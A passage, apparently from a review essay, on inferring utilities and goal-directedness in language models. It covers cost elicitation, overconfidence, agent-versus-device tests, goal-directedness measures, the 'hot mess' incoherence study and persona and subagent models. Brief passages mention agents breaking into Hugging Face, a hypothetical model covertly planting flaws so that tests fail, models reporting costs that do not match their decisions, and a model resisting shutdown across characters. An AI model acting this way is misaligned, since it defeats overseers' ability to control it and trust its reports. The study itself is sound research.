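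The option to defer adds a second threshold. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed case and 0.5 for deferring, and let p be the probability that the patient is ill. Calling the patient healthy has an expected penalty of 4p, which is less than 0.5 when p is below 0.125. Calling the patient ill has an expected penalty of 1 − p, which is less than 0.5 when p is above 0.5. So the model should defer when p is between 0.125 and 0.5, and an observer can infer the penalties from where it starts and stops deferring. The researchers allowed for noise in the usual way and checked how often the model's decision was the best one given its stated probability and fitted penalties.

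They found substantial but imperfect consistency. They also asked each model what costs it used and, in other trials, told it which costs to use. For all of the models, the reported costs didn't match the ones that best explained their decisions, and none of the models reliably adopted the costs that a user specified. A hospital therefore couldn't rely on such a model's own account of how it weighs a missed case, or assume that an instruction had changed that weighting.

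Despite the inconsistency, Yamin and colleagues used the fitted costs to predict how much a model's decisions would improve if it were given corrected costs or the true probabilities. They then put this information in the prompt and compared the results with their predictions. This is a harder test than predicting held-out choices of the same kind, because one part of the decision changes while the other is supposed to stay the same. The predictions were a useful measure of how much there was to gain from changing a model's costs.

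### A dollar for working code

Models also need beliefs about themselves, such as whether they can do a job they are about to take on. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models contracts to write short programs. Before deciding whether to accept each contract, a model estimated its chance of success. If it accepted, it earned $1 for a program that worked and lost $1 for one that didn't. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could do half of them, which meant accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

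All the models were overconfident, including recent ones such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But given their estimates, their decisions were roughly those of an expected-utility maximiser. They took on too much work because they expected to succeed, and the fault lay in their beliefs more than in how they acted on them. An observer who assumed that their beliefs were accurate would have concluded that they enjoyed gambling. (The models gave their estimates and made their decisions in the same conversation, which makes agreement easier to achieve than in the medical experiments. A model that has just written "80%" has an obvious reason to accept.)

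Each model received nine contracts in a row, along with the results of its earlier ones. GPT-4.1 learned almost nothing from its failures. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut the share it accepted to about half by the fifth contract and began to make a profit. Its predicted success rate fell much less than its acceptance rate, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as strong risk aversion. If a model predicts a 70% chance of success and still declines, it must weigh losing a dollar more than about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as heavily as gaining one.

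But the clinical threshold has the same ambiguity. Claude Sonnet 3.5 may have learned from its failures that its real chance of success was below a half, but kept giving high estimates out of habit. Yamin and colleagues' first test could help resolve this. If the model succeeded more often on the contracts it accepted than on those it declined at the same stated confidence, its decisions would reflect information missing from its estimates.

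### From one game to another

In games with other players, a model's choices also depend on what it expects them to do and how far ahead it looks. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates these influences together. Three models played three games of up to five rounds with a scripted partner. Players contribute to a common project in the first game, pay to reduce the risk of a shared loss in the second, and draw on a resource that can run out in the third. Their choices also affect an imaginary environment.

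The researchers described each player's preferences with a single utility function:

U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − e|X − Y| + gE

X is the player's money, Y is the partner's and E is the benefit to the environment. The weight m measures how much the player cares about money, and a is the share of that concern that goes to the partner. The weight e measures dislike of inequality, and g measures concern for the environment.

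The weights can't be read directly from a player's choices. Suppose, using invented amounts, that each token a player contributes returns 0.4 to her and gives 0.8 to her partner. Contributing a token loses her 0.6, so if she cares only about the money they each receive and considers only the current round, she will contribute only if a, the weight on her partner's money, is above about 0.43. But if her partner copies whatever she did in the previous round, a token from her now brings a token from him in the next round, which is worth 0.8 to her. An entirely selfish player who looks one round ahead therefore gains 0.2 by contributing and will do so in every round but the last, so her choices before the last round don't show whether she is generous or looking ahead.

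Abels and colleagues therefore estimated the weights along with several decision habits: how much a player discounts the future, how often it considers only the current round, how closely it follows its own valuations, whether it tends to repeat itself, and how often it picks at random. They told the models the partner's rule, so they didn't have to guess what a model expected its partner to do, provided the model treated the rule as true. They also varied the number of rounds, the stakes and the starting money over 500 scenarios per game, so that different explanations would predict different choices.

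A second set of estimates of the same weights came from 15 tests, ten established and five new, in which a model divides money or pays for environmental benefits without any strategic interaction. These weights did not consistently predict how the model played the games. The weights and habits fitted to one game did help predict play in the others. So preferences can carry over to some extent, at least between settings that require similar decisions. A developer who wants to know how a model will manage a shared resource would do better to watch it play a related game than to give it tests like these.

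The models' preferences in these experiments came largely from instructions, so the same model could have different preferences in different conversations. Abels and colleagues gave each model 24 profiles in turn, such as caring only about its own money or putting the environment first, and used the same profiles in the games and the other tests. The weights they recovered broadly followed the instructions but departed from them in ways that depended on the model and the game.

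## When is a network better described as something other than a single agent?

A utility function fitted to a network's choices may be the wrong kind of description even if it predicts most of them. The network might be following a fixed rule, playing a character that lasts for one conversation, or giving answers that are a compromise between several competing tendencies. Any behaviour fits some utility function, so a good fit doesn't show that the network is best described as a single agent. Researchers have to compare that description with a specific alternative.

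### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) made such a comparison in *Agents and Devices*, using Dennett's idea that we can explain a system either mechanically or by its beliefs and desires. A device description gives a rule that turns inputs into outputs, while an agent description gives the goal the system is trying to achieve. A falling stone is better described as a device, because wanting to reach the ground wouldn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat the room if it's too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo is much easier to describe as trying to win than by listing its parameters.

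An observer starts by giving the two kinds of description equal probability. After watching the system, the observer calculates

P(agent) = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over the agent descriptions, and D is the same average for the device descriptions.

In the paper's test world, a triangle moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. Each agent heads for one balloon by the shortest route, making mistakes at some unknown rate. Each device reacts only to its last move and what is in the cell ahead. With four moves and six kinds of cell, a device can face 24 situations, so there are about 280 trillion possible rules.

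Suppose the triangle goes five steps right and then five steps up to the red balloon. At each point, only one move follows the shortest route, and the triangle turns even though the cell ahead is empty. The paper's formulas give these moves a probability of about 2.3% under the agent descriptions and 0.003% under the device descriptions, so the triangle is 99.9% likely to be an agent. Now suppose it makes one 40-step lap of the room, turns only at walls, and ignores the balloons. If half of its steps take it closer to any given balloon, the lap is billions of times more probable under the device descriptions than under the agent descriptions.

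This depends on having the right list of goals. A triangle heading for an unmarked corner could look like a device, because reaching that corner is not on the list. The observer could instead consider every goal and every rule that a computer program can express, and favour shorter programs, as AIXI does. But a program for a device can contain a general-purpose planner and a goal, so the agent description can never be much shorter than the best device description. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about planners and rewards relied on the same construction. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run, which would count against devices that contain planners. But if the time agents spend planning is not penalised, nearly everything may look like an agent, so they also suggest a heavier penalty for complicated goals. They acknowledge that the answer is relative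 to the observer's assumptions.

### What if the controls were reversed?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Applying this criterion calls for an experiment, such as secretly reversing the steering of a toy car. A child driving the car towards a ramp would soon start turning the wheel the other way, and so counts as an agent. A thermostat wired by mistake to a cooler instead of a heater would keep switching the cooler on in a cold room, so it does not count as one.

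It isn't obvious how to apply this test to a trained network. If we reversed the controls in CoinRun, the network would probably keep pressing the button that used to move the character right. But if we had reversed them before training, the network would have learned to press the other button. So the network passes the test if we count training as part of the system, and probably fails if we don't. A language model can be more flexible, because someone can often tell it about the change during a conversation.

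Researchers don't need a list of candidate goals for this test, but they do have to change something that the goal depends on. If a network's goal is to reach the end of the level, moving the end might reveal this, but moving the coin wouldn't. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) adds that researchers have to label by hand which variables describe how the world works and which describe what happens in it. The test also gives only a yes-or-no answer.

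Their own measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is a matter of degree. It asks how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. Entropy is a measure of randomness. For every level of success that the system could have, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes as little as possible beyond the goal. With a single decision between n actions, this gives the same kind of noisy choice as in inverse reinforcement learning: the probability p(a) of an action is proportional to e^(βU(a)), where U is the action's utility. The score is then

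MEG = the highest average of [ln p(a) − ln(1/n)] that any value of β gives

where the average is over what the system actually does.

In their example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has utility 1 and missing it has utility −1. The best prediction has β = ln 2, which also gives the mouse an 80% chance of moving towards the cheese. The average of ln p(a) is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln ½ = −0.69 for random guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because that is just as unlikely to happen by chance.

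Suppose instead that the mouse always goes left, wherever the cheese is. Its score for wanting cheese is 0, but its score for wanting to be on the left is 0.69. When the utility function is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues take the best score within a chosen class of utility functions. The mouse is as goal-directed as possible if the class lets utility depend on its position, but not goal-directed at all if utility can depend only on the cheese. The highest possible score also rises with the number of decisions and options, so a network that plays a long game can score higher than one that answers a single question, even if it is no more single-minded.

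### Ability and effort

A mouse with a poor sense of smell would get a low score even if it cared about nothing but cheese. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to correct for this by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used all its abilities:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R\* − R₀)

Here R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R\* is the estimated average result if the model made full use of its abilities. Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random towers average 15 cm, and the model measures blocks accurately enough to average 17.5 cm. If its towers average only 16.5 cm, it scores 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. A less capable model would still score 1 if it made full use of its abilities.

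The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world with three to five blocks. Each measurement of a block was off by about 10%, but the models could measure each block any number of times. To estimate R\*, the researchers tested the relevant skills separately, for example by asking a model only for the height of one block. They then simulated how well an agent with those skills would do on the whole task.

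Most models performed below their own abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but did not. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use of their abilities. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks, and in a similar order for how readily they rebuilt a fallen tower. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they remained well below its abilities.

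These results concern only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, which would give the models a reason to stop measuring. A low score may therefore show that a model has another goal as well, rather than no goal. The calculation also assumes that a model tries harder on a small task than on a large one. If it also put little effort into measuring a single block, the researchers will have underestimated its abilities and overestimated its effort.

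Results depend on more than effort and ability. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that behavioural measures have problems when goals are vague or the system is uncertain about its situation. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, therefore examined the model's internals as well as its behaviour. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, text mazes and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. They also trained a probe to reconstruct the model's internal map of the maze. The reconstructed map put the model and the goal in roughly the right places but was vague about the walls.

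On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze were correct on the reconstructed map. So a model can make a wrong move because it is wrong about where things are, while still trying to reach the goal. But some of these matches would happen by chance, especially in open mazes, where several directions can be equally good. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real maze better than the reconstructed map, so the probe can't have recovered everything the model was using. When the researchers altered the activity at a single layer in the places the probe had read, the model's moves didn't change, so it is uncertain whether the model acts on the map.

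In the mazes, objects could also influence the model without being useful to it. When it needed a key to open a door, the model always collected the key and reached the goal. With the door gone, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A utility function with a small reward for keys could describe this behaviour, but so could "approach keys", a simple rule of the kind that describes a device.

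### Bias, variance and the hot mess

Mistakes that differ every time are harder to explain by a wrong map or an extra goal. In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent things behave less coherently, and called this the hot mess theory. In January 2026 he and others tested it on AI models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error on a task into two parts:

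error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from that average. The researchers define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose a model answers the same question four times and gives the correct option a probability of 1, 1, 1 and 0.2. The average is 0.8, which is 0.2 too low, so the squared bias is 0.04. The answers differ from their average by 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and the mean squared difference is 0.12. The total error is the sum, 0.16, and the incoherence is 0.12/0.16 = 75%. The main measure for multiple-choice questions used logarithms instead of squares, but both versions gave similar results.

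They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, an open family of models, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included:

- multiple-choice questions about science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU);
- SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software and automatic tests check the result;
- questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its goals.

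In all these settings, incoherence was higher on questions that took more reasoning or more actions. Such questions also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question. On GPQA and SWE-bench, they split the attempts at the median length. The longer attempts were more incoherent but about equally successful.

Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily cause incoherence. A model that is uncertain between two answers may switch between them for a long time before picking one, in which case its uncertainty explains both the length and the inconsistency. With a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several attempts reduced it more. With o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts averaged, while the bias stayed the same.

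Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on MMLU at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were less incoherent on easy questions but equally or more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the researchers call this last trend noisy. As in the ladder experiment, larger models aren't reliably more consistent. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance.

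Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. But they note that they chose tasks where the training objective and the intended objective were, as far as they could tell, the same. They expect that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias will become the larger part of the error as models improve. The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked together towards the same unintended result, which random errors would not easily explain.

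### Does inconsistency show that there is no goal?

Measuring incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance doesn't show whether a system has a goal. An archer whose arrows land all around the bullseye has no bias, so all of her error counts as incoherent even though she is aiming at the target. A stone has no goal, but if it always rolls to the same wrong place, none of its error counts as incoherent.

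This problem is worse on the software tasks, where each automatic test counts as 1 if the program passes and 0 if it fails, and the correct result is always 1. If a model passes a test with probability p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). These add up to 1 − p, so its incoherence on that test is p. By this measure, a model that never passes is perfectly coherent, and one that passes nine times out of ten is 90% incoherent. So incoherence can rise simply because a model has started to pass tests it used to fail every time. This doesn't explain why longer attempts are more incoherent, since they were about as successful as shorter ones, but it makes the trend with scale harder to interpret.

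Variance also depends on what the researchers measure. Suppose a model has the goal of making a program fail without anyone noticing, and plants a different flaw each time. The tests the program fails will vary between attempts, so the model will look incoherent. Its behaviour would look perfectly consistent if the researchers measured whether the program contained a hidden flaw. Hägele and colleagues measure bias relative to the tester's target, so they can't rule out a consistent goal that the tester hasn't thought of. Their measure does show whether repeating a task and combining the answers would reduce errors, which is useful to know whether or not the model has a goal.

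Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, published in June, try to distinguish having the wrong values from failing to act on the right ones. They stipulate a utility function and measure how much utility a model loses compared with ideal reasoning. In conversations, an answer gets 1 if a judge prefers it to an answer that people liked, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it loses. In mathematics and programming, a correct answer gets 1 and a wrong one 0. They found a loss in every model and on every benchmark they tested. Further training towards the desired values reduced the loss without eliminating it, and so did combining several answers. Longer reasoning helped too, but less and less as it went on. (This is compatible with the hot mess results, because a model can make fewer errors even as a larger share of them comes from variance.)

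For mathematics, though, the ideal reasoner is always right. A model that solves 80% of the problems has a loss of 0.2, which counts as irrationality even if the model doesn't know enough mathematics to solve the rest. Everitt's group would first ask what the model is capable of. Because Qian and He chose the utility function themselves, a model that was deliberately pursuing something else would also look irrational. They measured the model's distance from an ideal they constructed, which doesn't show why the model falls short.

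The most persuasive evidence comes from having a model judge the answers. On one set of conversations, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own answers an average score of 0.52 and gave 0.64 to answers from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model that stood in for the ideal reasoner. Llama's answers therefore fell short by its own standard. But falling short in this way isn't necessarily irrational, since most people can recognise a better novel than they could write.

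### Characters in a conversation

A model's answers may also vary because different characters are giving them. In 2022 a writer known as janus compared a language model to a simulator. A network that predicts text has to continue the words of all sorts of people, so it learns to produce many characters. On this view the characters may have goals but the network has none, just as the laws of physics have no goals although they govern people who do.

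Murray Shanahan and colleagues developed a similar account in 2023, in which a chatbot plays a role. They illustrated it with the game of twenty questions, where one player thinks of an object and answers questions about it. A language model may say that it has thought of an object, but if you ask what it is and then regenerate the answer, the model can name a different object that also fits everything it has said, because it never settled on one. Similarly, a model may not have settled on one character at the start of a conversation, and what it says as the conversation continues narrows down which characters it could be.

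A utility function could accurately describe one of these characters but not the network. When Mazeika's group asked a model to answer as Bernie Sanders and as Donald Trump, they got very different utilities from the same parameters. The usual tests of stability, such as translating a question into French or adding typos, can't show whether the default utilities belong to the network or to its default character, because the model keeps playing the same helpful assistant.

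According to a review by Ajayi and colleagues, recent experiments suggest that characters correspond to stable internal states that affect many kinds of behaviour at once. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues found directions in models' internal activity that correspond to traits such as malice and flattery, and could strengthen a trait by adding more of its direction. In 2026 Christina Lu and colleagues found a direction that indicates how close a model is to its usual assistant character. Models moved away from that character in some conversations, such as those with emotionally vulnerable users. A change of character would also help to explain why training on insecure code made GPT-4o hostile in answers unrelated to code.

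If a separate utility function for each character predicts new choices much better than a single one for the network, the extra complexity is worthwhile. The case for describing the network as several characters would be stronger if altering one internal direction changed a whole set of preferences together. A preference that appeared in every character, including those with no reason to have it, would instead be evidence of a goal belonging to the network itself. An example would be a model that protected itself from shutdown whether it was playing an assistant, a monk or a teapot.

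### A pool of subagents

Several agents might also contribute to every answer. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, model a network as a pool of subagents. (This is the Richard Ngo who named realism about rationality.) Each subagent i is a probability distribution Pᵢ over outcomes, such as the possible next words, and the utility it assigns to an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives it. The network combines them by multiplication:

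P(outcome) = P₁(outcome)^β₁ × P₂(outcome)^β₂ × … / Z

The weights β add up to 1, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The researchers chose logarithms because training on text scores a network by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right word.

They ask when every subagent would be better off in the pool, judged by its own utilities. With only two outcomes, two subagents that disagree can't both gain, because anything that makes an outcome more likely makes the other less likely. With three or more outcomes, all of them can gain. Suppose two subagents with equal weight are choosing a drink:

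| | Tea | Coffee | Beer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First subagent | 70% | 29.9% | 0.1% |
| Second subagent | 70% | 0.1% | 29.9% |
| Pool | 95.3% | 2.35% | 2.35% |
| Simple average | 70% | 15% | 15% |

Each subagent almost rules out the other's second choice, so the pool nearly always picks tea. Each subagent's expected utility rises from about −0.62 when it acts alone to −0.53 in the pool. Simple averaging, which amounts to tossing a coin to decide which subagent chooses, lowers each subagent's expected utility to about −1.47. Lee and colleagues prove that simple averaging can never make some members better off without making others worse off.

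They also use the model to analyse the Waluigi effect, in which training a network to play a good character may also make its evil opposite easier to bring out. In their model, deliberately bringing out the bad character and then suppressing it reduces misalignment more than only reinforcing the good one, at least for small changes. This is a theorem about pools of distributions, and someone would have to check whether it holds for trained networks.

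The argument is weakest where it infers utility from probability. A weather forecaster who gives rain a 90% chance may be hoping for sunshine. A network that predicts text is trained to give likely words a high probability, but that doesn't mean that it, or any part of it, wants the events those words describe. Lee and colleagues draw on a theory in which an agent acts by predicting what it wants and then making the prediction come true. That theory fits a system that chooses its own actions better than one that forecasts other people's words.

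The pool is also too easy to fit, because many different sets of subagents have distributions that multiply to give the same result, just as many pairs of numbers multiply to give 12. To have reason to believe in a particular set, researchers would need to identify each subagent independently of the fit, for instance by finding a direction in the network's activity that corresponds to it.

They could then test the pool against the idea that the model plays one character at a time. They would first bring out each drinker separately and measure what it chooses. If the ordinary model becomes one or the other at random in each conversation, it should order coffee 15% of the time. If both drinkers influence every choice with equal weight, it should order coffee only about 2% of the time. A single utility function with some noise could match either figure, so the researchers would also need to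 weaken one drinker inside the network. If the pool is correct, cutting the coffee drinker's weight to a quarter should make beer about 17 times as likely as coffee, and tea should still be the most common order.
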